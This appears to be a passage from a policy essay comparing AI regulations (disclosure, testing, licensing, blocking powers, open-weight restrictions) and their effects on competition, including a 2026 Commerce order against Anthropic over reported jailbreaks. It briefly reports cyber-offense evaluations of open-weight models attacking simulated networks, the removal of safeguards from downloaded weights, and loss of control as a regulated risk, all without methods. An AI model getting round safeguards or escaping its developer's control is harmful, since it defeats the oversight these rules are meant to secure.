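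| Rule | What the developer submits | Who examines it | How long it takes | What happens on refusal | How it can exclude a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A safety framework and a report on each model | Anyone who reads them | No wait | Nobody can refuse; fines for missing or false reports | Only through the cost of the reports |
| Mandatory testing | Access to the model and often to internal records | An agency or outside auditor | The length of the tests, plus any line for a tester | Nothing, unless the law attaches a consequence to a bad result | High fees or too few testers |
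| Power to block | Whatever evidence the government asks for | An official, sometimes a court | No wait unless the government acts | The developer withdraws, restricts or fixes the model | Vague grounds and unequal use |
| License to release | An application with test results | A regulator | Until the regulator decides | The model stays off the market | Slow decisions |
| License to develop | Plans for training and security | A regulator | Until the regulator decides | The developer can't train the model | Decisions that favor familiar applicants |

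California's SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) illustrates its limits with Elon Musk's company xAI, which complies by publishing a bare-bones framework that describes its safety practices in general terms. Its competitors typically publish much more, but the state has no realistic way to make xAI match them.

At the other extreme, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, proposed requiring permits to develop the most advanced systems. In *RTFB*, the blogger Mowshowitz reviewed the group's model bill, which also included hardware monitoring and emergency powers. A development permit gives officials more discretion than any other rule in the table. They have no model to test, so they must judge the applicant's plans and reputation, and a newcomer has little reputation.

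Delay also hurts newcomers more than incumbents. Suppose a startup has $60 million left and spends $10 million a month. A three-month wait for approval uses up half its money before it sells anything, and a six-month wait bankrupts it. An incumbent can keep selling its previous model while it waits.

A shortage of staff has opposite effects under the two strictest kinds of rule. Models reach the public unexamined if an agency with the power to block releases can't keep up, whereas a licensing agency that falls behind keeps harmless models off the market along with dangerous ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's analysis of OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal rules finds that the testing requirement would have real force only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that evaluates AI models, could keep pace with every frontier release.

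### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The United States had no licensing law for AI models in June 2026, but the government still restricted access to two. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 publicly three days earlier, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). The order applied both in the United States and abroad, and Fortune (2026) reported that it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, including Americans, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

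The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Anthropic said that officials were worried about reported "jailbreaks", ways of getting around a model's safeguards. It called these flaws minor and said that other companies' models had them too. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reports that the company also said applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new frontier releases.

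Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies a 2018 export control law as the most likely legal basis for the directive. The law lets Commerce privately tell a company that it needs a license for activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had regularly sent such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but it had never used this power so broadly. Commerce ended the directive on June 30, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of government measures.

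Bullock calls the result a de facto licensing regime and objects that Anthropic had no due process. Even if the danger was real, the order does badly on the tests for a safeguard. Outsiders couldn't trace how it would prevent harm. If other companies' models had the same flaws, the government had no safety reason to treat Anthropic differently. Requiring Anthropic to fix the flaws by a deadline might have protected the public equally well with much less disruption.

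Some people suspected a political motive, because the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. The evidence is circumstantial. A news report reproduced by the Office of Rep. Lieu describes White House clampdowns on OpenAI's advanced models as well, which suggests that officials weren't targeting only Anthropic. But an official who wanted to punish a company could send the same kind of letter, and the public would have no way to tell that this was the motive.

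The episode shows that incumbents do not always gain from state control. Anthropic, one of the two largest model developers, lost its best products for 18 days while its main rivals kept selling theirs. It was large enough to absorb the loss, but a startup with a single model might not have survived. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. A large cloud company can add such controls far more easily than a small developer.

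### What Anthropic has asked for

Anthropic responded to the order by supporting a blocking power in principle, as long as a law sets out a fair and transparent process for using it, according to XPR Media's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Amodei's June essay describes what such a law might contain. Before that, he had mainly supported transparency laws, because nobody knew exactly which risks would appear or how best to test for them. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft.

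Under the June plan, a qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a model's release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. The law would have to include protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Developers would also have to protect their model weights from theft and report incidents promptly.

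The comparison with aviation makes sense for the danger of AI, but less so for the timing of approval. Airlines fly the same aircraft design for decades, so a manufacturer can recover from a long certification. A three-month test could use up most of a new AI model's lead over its competitors, and Amodei's essay sets no time limit on testing.

In October, Politico published a much more specific draft bill that Anthropic had been privately showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators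 would have 72 hours after an assessment to report such a risk. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) considers this draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. To stop a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to Commerce or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public, but would not have to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market. It is also unclear whether a 1% chance of an epidemic that could kill millions would count as an imminent risk.

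Hashim thinks the draft reflects the fears of a company that the government had already targeted. That seems right, and it makes the draft a poor example of an incumbent trying to exclude rivals. A blocking power that officials can hardly use protects newcomers as well as Anthropic from unfair treatment. The draft looks more like corrosive capture. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the section on overriding state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems.

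*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a stricter law with five principles. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to testing and auditing, and admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company with access like an employee's. The remaining principles are a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors, and a slower pace for frontier AI in general. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators.

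The essay also treats state laws differently than the October draft does. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed. Amodei adds that obeying the law shouldn't protect a developer from being sued for carelessness.

Of the five principles, the speed limit could affect competition the most, because a limit on every developer would permanently protect the leader, while a limit only at the frontier would help its challengers. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some measure of capability and a newcomer's scores 60. If the law limits every developer to 20% growth a year, the newcomer will always be 40% behind. If the limit applies only to the leader and the newcomer can grow by 50% a year, the newcomer will catch up in about 2.3 years.

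If the danger comes from abilities nobody has seen before, the limit should apply only to models that would go beyond the current frontier. It should also expire unless legislators renew it, because even a well-designed limit will favor some firms over others. A company with thousands of employees can easily accommodate a few embedded evaluators, but a small developer would probably need the government to pay for them.

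### The three bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to creating a blocking power without requiring a license. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the July version would require each of the very largest developers to hire a licensed independent verification organization. These private organizations would have access to unredacted records at any time and would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. If an organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

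The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days, and the developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

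The July version also made this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. This would have ruled out another secret letter on those grounds, though perhaps not one citing some other danger. The July version also accounted for marginal risk by counting a model's help with a weapon only if the same help wasn't otherwise publicly available.

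These are good protections, but an order could still do a lot of damage. A provisional order followed by a final one could keep a model off the market for 135 days. Even if the developer then won its case, open-weight models might have caught up in the meantime. Smaller frontier developers, which would have the least money to fight an emergency order, would be exempt from the continuing assessments but not from these orders.

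According to Hashim and colleagues, Trahan's revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act also relies on private verification organizations, but its approval requirement makes it a licensing law. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. For example, the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. A law would at least make the government's demands easier to predict and challenge.

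The safety case for a license is that some mistakes are irreversible. A thief or a terrorist may need a model for only a few days, and blocking it later can't undo the help it gave. But overcautious officials may keep a newcomer waiting longer than it can afford. Letting the developer go ahead after a deadline would solve that problem, but an overloaded regulator might then let a dangerous model through. A reasonable compromise would let the regulator extend the deadline once, if it states in writing which test result worries it.

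Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people involved in AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) says that developers would have due process and that states could adopt stronger rules.

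Testing before internal use would catch dangers that a rule on released models misses. But the evaluators would need rare skills, and if the government sent the few it had to the leading developers first, a newcomer might wait months for one. The bill's timing is also a weakness, because the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. During that time, the Secretary might be able to halt a model without published standards for judging it, and so make the kind of decision that Anthropic faced in June.

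### Who should examine the models

A government agency doesn't need to win customers, so it has less reason than a private auditor to please developers, but it can still become dependent on them. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of these planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI agency without enough experts would also be tempted to rely on developers' employees. Elected officials can also pressure an agency to help a friendly company or punish an unfriendly one.

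Bullock would address the shortage of experts by starting to build the agency now, because expertise takes years to develop. The Great American AI Act, the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have given CAISI $100 million a year. Bullock concedes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has shown little interest in AI safety, so the new agency might do poor work at first. Amodei would address political pressure by limiting the power to block releases to four risks and guarding against favoritism. The FRONTIER Act applies the same idea more concretely, through written findings and court review.

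The main alternative is what the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call "regulatory markets". The government sets the required results and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every developer must hire one, but may choose which. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government revokes the license of any that fails to deliver the results. Amodei's June plan would allow either this system or a government agency. In a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, similarly calls for a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes.

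The risk is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. Bullock expects this to happen under Illinois's audit law, which lets developers pick and pay their auditors but gives the state no explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of losing a license to prevent it. That threat works best when failures are common enough to count. A government can compare the crash rates of cars that different companies inspected, but it can't wait for several AI-assisted epidemics to identify careless auditors.

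The threat of losing a license is weaker still because there are so few frontier developers. Suppose each client pays an auditor $3 million a year for five years, or $15 million in total. If failing a client's model carries a 50% chance of losing the contract, an honest failing report costs the auditor $7.5 million on average. Now suppose a false pass has a 10% chance of being discovered, in which case the auditor loses its license. An auditor with five clients would lose $75 million, so a false pass also costs it $7.5 million on average, and it has no financial reason to prefer the honest report. For an auditor with two clients, a false pass costs only $3 million on average. If several auditors split five to ten developers, most will have very few clients, so more competition among auditors could make their reports less reliable.

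An agency could remove most of this incentive by assigning auditors to developers and paying them from a common fund. The July version of the FRONTIER Act is more modest, requiring licenses for auditors and a yearly report to Congress on whether they are really independent of the industry.

Ball's private governance plan is voluntary. The government would license private bodies to write safety standards and certify developers that meet them. In return, a certified developer couldn't be sued when a customer misused its model to harm someone, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. A newcomer could skip certification and still release its model, so the plan restricts entry less than any mandatory test. But the private bodies would have to attract developers, which again gives them a reason to be lenient. To guard against this, the government would periodically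 review these bodies and could revoke their licenses.

Ball's plan also takes away a victim's right to compensation in many cases, in exchange for a certificate that may not mean much. Amodei rejects that exchange in the November essay, even though Anthropic would benefit from the protection from lawsuits. Amodei is more convincing here, because the threat of a lawsuit gives a developer a reason to be careful about dangers the standard doesn't cover.

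Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes that the government examine models first, because no private market for this work exists yet. The government could later hand the work to private bodies it has approved, while keeping the authority to act itself. This order is probably best, because private auditors will depend heavily on each client while there are so few frontier developers, and a public agency that runs the tests itself can learn enough to recognize bad auditing later.

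### How the proposals do on the tests

The table applies the six test questions to the proposals that set out a procedure for testing or blocking models.

| Proposal | Harm and route | Hazard or identity | Cost to a newcomer | Who decides | Less excluding option | Appeal and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's June plan | Tests for four named risks, then a possible block | Hazard, once a model passes a compute threshold | Full tests, unless the public pays | Government, using outside tests | Free screening before full tests | Calls for protection against favoritism but sets no procedure |
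| Anthropic's October draft | Blocks imminent mass harm from three named sources | Hazard | An evaluator's fee, but little risk of an unfair block | A federal court | None obvious | A court must agree before any block |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Continuing assessment, then emergency orders | Size for assessments, hazard for orders | Low unless it receives an order | Secretary of Commerce | Restricting only the dangerous use | Hearing, court review and orders that expire |
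| MONITOR Act | Keeps advanced models off the market until approval | Capability of the model | A wait without income | Commerce regulator, using private verifiers | Approval only for models that do badly in screening | Most needs a deadline for decisions |
| SAFE AI Act | Tests before internal use and release | Federal safety standards for frontier models | Meeting the standards and waiting for evaluators | Commerce Department | Faster review for models that add little risk | Sponsors promise due process |

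A faster review would help newcomers most, because their first models are usually less capable than the leaders'. Drug regulators already let a company sell a generic drug without repeating the original clinical trials if it can show that its product is equivalent to one already on sale. An AI regulator could likewise skip most tests of dangerous knowledge when a new model is clearly weaker than several that the public can already use. It would still need to check the newcomer's safeguards and how the model behaves without supervision, since two models with the same abilities can differ greatly in both.

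## Restrictions on open-weight models

A regulator that finds a closed model too dangerous can order its developer to switch it off, but people who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it whatever the developer does. The decision to publish the weights therefore matters a great deal for safety. But a ban on publishing would be unusually harmful to competition, because much of the downward pressure on AI prices comes from open-weight models. The evidence so far supports blocking the release of an open-weight model that is clearly more dangerous than those already available, but not a general ban.

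### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

Once a model's weights are public, the developer can't recall the copies or see what people do with them. It also can't rely on the safeguards it trained into the model. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing office, warns that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, no matter how well they resist hostile prompts. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) describes the same three problems and adds that misuse of open-weight models is harder to trace.

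Users benefit from the same lack of control. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patient data to anyone, and no supplier can change the model or take it away. When the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to shut off its two best models for 18 days in June 2026, customers had to find a replacement, which they would not have needed if they had been running a downloaded model.

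Researchers, including some who work on AI safety, also depend on open weights, which let them examine and modify a model directly. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, says that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

### Marginal risk

The danger of publishing a model's weights depends largely on the model's marginal risk, which is the harm it adds to what other tools already allow. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a procedure for assessing this risk. An analyst first names a specific threat, such as an attack on a hospital's computers, then works out how serious it would be without open models and how well existing defenses deal with it. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that open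 models make the threat worse, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states what remains uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues found that the research of the time was too incomplete to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse. The models they considered were far weaker than today's.

The calculation itself is simple:

extra harm = N × (p₁ − p₀) × L

where N is the number of attempted attacks, p₁ the chance that one succeeds with the new model, p₀ the chance with the best tool attackers already have, and L the average loss. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, a success costs the victim $500,000, and the new model raises the success rate from 2% to 3%. It adds 100 successful attacks and $50 million in losses. If another open-weight model had already raised the rate to 2.9%, the new one would add only 10 attacks and $5 million.

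It is easy to get p₀ wrong. A closed model may be much better at hacking than an open-weight one, but a criminal can't make full use of it if the developer blocks most attempts. An open-weight model months behind it can therefore still add real danger.

Comparing each model only with the previous one can also hide a large total increase. If ten releases each raise the success rate by 0.1 percentage points, each adds $5 million a year, and together they add $50 million. A regulator should also compare new models with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available when the rule took effect.

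### How far open models trail

The best evidence concerns cyberattacks. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a closed model nearly seven months older.

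AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was stronger than GLM-5.2. On average, K3 reached step 17 of the same network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models, and it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. In another test, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in a part of the Chrome browser. The best US models ran code of their choice, the most serious outcome, on an average of 20 flaws, while K3 did so on none. The testers had switched off the US models' usual safeguards, and K3's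 safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

K3 could thus at least occasionally break into a small, badly protected network. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is a poor guide to what K3 could do against a well-run bank.

Later measurements gave similar results. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index from Epoch AI to assess GLM-5.3, another Z.ai model. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured how many days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared a newer Moonshot model with one that Anthropic released in June.

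| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | How far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Cyber | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Broadly the same as in July |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

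The danger from open-weight models can grow even if the gap between them and closed models stays the same. Closed models became much better at hacking in the spring of 2026, and by November anyone could download a model about as good as Anthropic's from June. Part of the gap may come from developers' caution. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai delayed publishing that model's weights because of the cybersecurity risk.

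There is much less evidence on biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards block fewer sensitive biological questions than US models' safeguards do, but this does not establish how much the answers would help someone make a weapon.

### What open models do for prices and investment

AISI's tests also allow useful price comparisons because they matched models of similar ability. On tasks that both models always solved, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. These figures are based on hacking tasks and the developers' advertised prices, so the savings on ordinary office work may be quite different.

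The newest open models aren't always cheap. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that K3 beat leading American models in blind coding tests at roughly 40% lower cost. Dean Ball, whose work on thresholds and private governance was discussed earlier, found K3 "very token hungry" and doubted that it was cheap to run. Even so, K3 may have benefited people who never used it, because OpenAI cut the prices of two of its models right after K3's weights came out.

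Open-weight models are also widely used. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Fireworks, a company that runs models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. The comparison uses figures from different months and is a poor guide to revenue, because open-weight tokens are cheap.

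Ball argues that open-weight models slow AI development by discouraging investment in new frontier models. Stout (2026) replies in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that free substitutes are no threat if customers will still pay for the best model, and that if they won't, customers have judged that it isn't worth its price.

That answer is a little too simple. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to train and earns $500 million a month above its running costs until an open-weight model catches up. The developer breaks even with a six-month lead but loses $1 billion with a four-month lead, even though customers valued the model highly while it was ahead. So Ball's mechanism is possible, but it doesn't seem strong so far. Investors still put huge sums into OpenAI and Anthropic in the first half of 2026, when open models were only about four months behind.

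In economic theory, too, more openness is not always better. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models an incumbent developer, a new developer, and a firm that adapts models for customers. Openness lets the newcomer learn from the incumbent, but it also attracts users, whose activity makes the incumbent's model cheaper to adapt later. The incumbent chooses to be fairly open when this second effect is weak or very strong. When the effect is in between, the incumbent is less open, to stop the newcomer from learning. A law that requires openness can then backfire, because an incumbent that can't protect its advantage invests less, and everyone may end up worse off. This is a reason not to force companies to open their models, but it doesn't support a law that forbids them to.

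Some US officials also treat the Chinese models as a trade problem, in which a subsidized rival sells below cost to damage an industry. Stout points out that this is normally profitable only if the seller can raise its prices later. A developer that has given away its weights would find that very difficult, because customers could keep using the old model for free.

### The July 2026 dispute

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The day after the release, Ball, a former White House adviser who by then worked at OpenAI, posted a prediction about how the Trump administration would respond. Ball's post, which onusoz (2026) reproduces in full, says that the administration's best strategy would be to create "large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models. Ball expected that this wouldn't require a ban. Agencies could issue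 warnings, even poorly justified ones, for instance that Chinese models might contain backdoors, and banks and other regulated companies would then stay away.

David Sacks, an investor and outside White House adviser on AI, asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture, which would benefit OpenAI. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) reports that Ball then denied proposing "ill-justified soft-law discouragement of Chinese AI" as a good idea. Sacks had reason to ask, because Ball's original post described a "happy middle ground" between too little regulatory risk and too much, which reads more like advice than a forecast. But the post is not evidence that OpenAI wanted the warnings, and Ball's prediction that officials will behave badly could still be correct.

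On July 22 Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Two days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but they ask the government to avoid premature restrictions. They argue that open models lower costs and keep customers from depending on one provider, that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that defenders need AI as capable as the AI attackers use.

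The letter initially had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, according to *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (McLauchlan, 2026). More than 230 companies and organizations eventually signed. OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier lab that declined, according to *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026). OpenAI's signature doesn't flatly contradict its earlier warnings, because the letter opposes premature restrictions without specifying when a restriction would be timely.

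In a July 27 post for Anthropic, Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Amodei argued that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about misuse, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses. Amodei instead asked for safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, along with tighter chip controls and action against industrial-scale distillation.

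Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* calls this reply ambiguous. Anthropic supports open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", but the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. A strict test could then have much the same effect as a ban. The test ought to measure how much danger the models add, because that determines whether such an effect would be wrong.

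Both sides had commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run an open model and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. They also disagree about the facts. Amodei doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gives the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly, while vaccines and treatments take years. Stout is thinking of cybersecurity, where millions of small organizations need cheap tools to spot phishing or check their logs and can't pay for a subscription to a frontier model. Both could easily be right, which is a good reason to judge a model's biological and cyber abilities separately.

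### Tests before release

Testers have to judge an open-weight model as if it had no safeguards, because users can remove them. They also can't count on monitoring to catch misuse or on a later recall to limit it. A model that would be safe enough as a monitored service may therefore fail testing if it is to be released for download. This stricter treatment reflects a real difference in hazard, though open developers could call it discrimination. An article in Tech Policy Press takes a similar position: banning open models is a terrible idea, but their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks.

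Testing needn't take long or leave a developer without income. Moonshot sold access to K3 for more than a week before it was due to publish the weights. The British and American testers reported their first results seven days after the launch, while the model was still closed. A law could require this sequence for highly capable models. The developer would first offer the model as a service, testers would examine it, and the developer could then publish the weights unless the testers found a serious danger by a fixed deadline. This would burden newcomers much less than requiring a license to release the weights, although they would have to own or rent enough computers to run the service.

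A failed test shouldn't lead to a permanent ban. The developer could remove the dangerous ability and try again, or publish the model once other open tools offer the same help. Anthropic says it and the company AE Studio have done promising research on training methods that could make open-weight models safer. If these methods work, they would protect the public better than any restriction on who may download a model.

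### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open models from some requirements, unless their models are among the most capable. Under Article 53, a developer that publishes a model's weights and architecture under a free and open-source license need not write technical documentation for regulators or for firms that build on the model. It must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, developers that charge for the model or forbid commercial use do not qualify for the exemption.

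The exemption also ends when a model poses a systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Training a model with 40 billion active weights on 30 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the model keeps the exemption. Training it on 50 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it loses the exemption whether or not the extra training has made it dangerous.

The extra documents are a small burden for a developer. The duties for systemic-risk models are harder to apply to open-weight models. For example, a developer must report serious incidents, but it may never hear about an accident involving a copy on someone else's computer. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, conclude more generally that existing rules aren't ready for models that nobody can recall. European regulators could require more work from developers of open-weight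 models before release and less afterward, when the developers can do little.

### Liability for later misuse

A court could make the developer pay damages when someone misuses a published model. This liability requires no license or waiting period, and it gives the developer a reason to look for dangers that no official test covers.

Strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm however careful they were, would probably end most open releases. Suppose a published model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss. The expected cost is $10 million a year, which Google could easily afford. A startup with $50 million couldn't insure itself against such a judgment at a reasonable price. But it could ignore the risk, since bankruptcy would limit what it has to pay. Strict liability could therefore deter careful small developers but not reckless ones.

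A negligence rule works better. The developer would pay damages if it skipped reasonable tests or ignored the results, but not merely because a stranger misused the model. The law also has to specify when responsibility passes to someone who alters the model. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have passed it to a firm that used large-scale computing and more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered model. That threshold protects developers from blame for other companies' large fine-tuning projects, but most malicious changes would cost far less.

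The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* calls for a safe harbor for open weights, which would protect those who meet its conditions from some legal claims. A safe harbor that required serious testing would resemble a negligence rule with clearer instructions, and small developers would gain most from the clarity. If the conditions were easy to meet, victims would lose their claims and get little in return.

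American courts also have little hold over a Chinese developer with no assets in the United States. An article in Lawfare mentions the idea of instead holding companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Hosts can watch for misuse, so it is reasonable to expect some care from them. But if liability drove them to drop the models, customers would run the weights themselves, with nobody monitoring for misuse.

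### Export controls on weights

Export controls can work on weights that are still secret. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule on advanced chips also required licenses to export the weights of some powerful closed models, but exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025. A government could go further and treat publication as an export. Developers would then need a license to release weights openly, and would face the delays and official discretion that come with licensing.

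After publication, export controls mostly fail. The obvious problem is that copies already exist in many countries. Stout explains the legal problems:

- US export regulations generally don't cover software that anyone can freely obtain.
- The Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of restricted foreign parties, limits what Americans may send to a company. It doesn't stop an American from downloading what the company has published.
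- The president's emergency economic powers don't extend to "informational materials". Courts relied on that exception when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

An article in Just Security adds that developers would have to check who their users are, which would destroy open access. It also argues that export controls do little about misuse within the United States, such as an attack on a hospital, because domestic users aren't receiving an export.

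Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Governments can regulate chips, hosting services and paid access to closed models, because each involves a company that can refuse a customer. Stout similarly recommends acting where companies can observe how people use a model. Such measures may slow the development of the next open-weight model, but they can't recall models that have already been released.

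### Procurement bans and official warnings

A government can refuse to use a model itself without banning it for everyone else. According to Webull, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said in the argument with Ball that a 2026 US law restricts certain uses of models from DeepSeek and its parent company, High Flyer, and allows waivers. Such a restriction can keep a suspect model away from military secrets, but it doesn't stop criminals from using the model, so officials shouldn't present it as protection against misuse.

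It also names companies instead of describing a hazard. That may be reasonable if the worry is that the Chinese government could influence those companies. But it would allow an American model with the same security flaw, and it might block a harmless use of a DeepSeek model on an isolated computer. Waivers solve part of this problem if agencies grant them.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, would instead use procurement to favor secure American open-weight models where agencies need to customize and host a model themselves. This would give new developers a customer, but it would still exclude equally safe foreign models, so a published security standard would be fairer than a nationality rule.

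Official warnings don't legally restrict anyone, but they can still change a market, because a cautious company may avoid any product that a regulator has criticized. Under the GDPR, websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, even though the law didn't require this. A vague warning about "Chinese AI" could similarly push a bank toward a big American developer, even when a little-known open model would be just as safe.

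CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is a good example of how to warn people. It names one model and describes weaknesses in its safeguards, but also reports that the model seemed potentially harder to hijack than other Chinese open models. Buyers can judge whether those findings matter to them, which they could not do with the backdoor bulletin Ball predicts. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that Chinese models must meet the same standards as American ones. That principle is sound, but Axios pointed out that the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own models yet.

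The table puts the six test questions to all of these instruments.

| Instrument | Harm and route | Hazard or identity | Cost to a newcomer | Who decides | Less excluding option | Appeal and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
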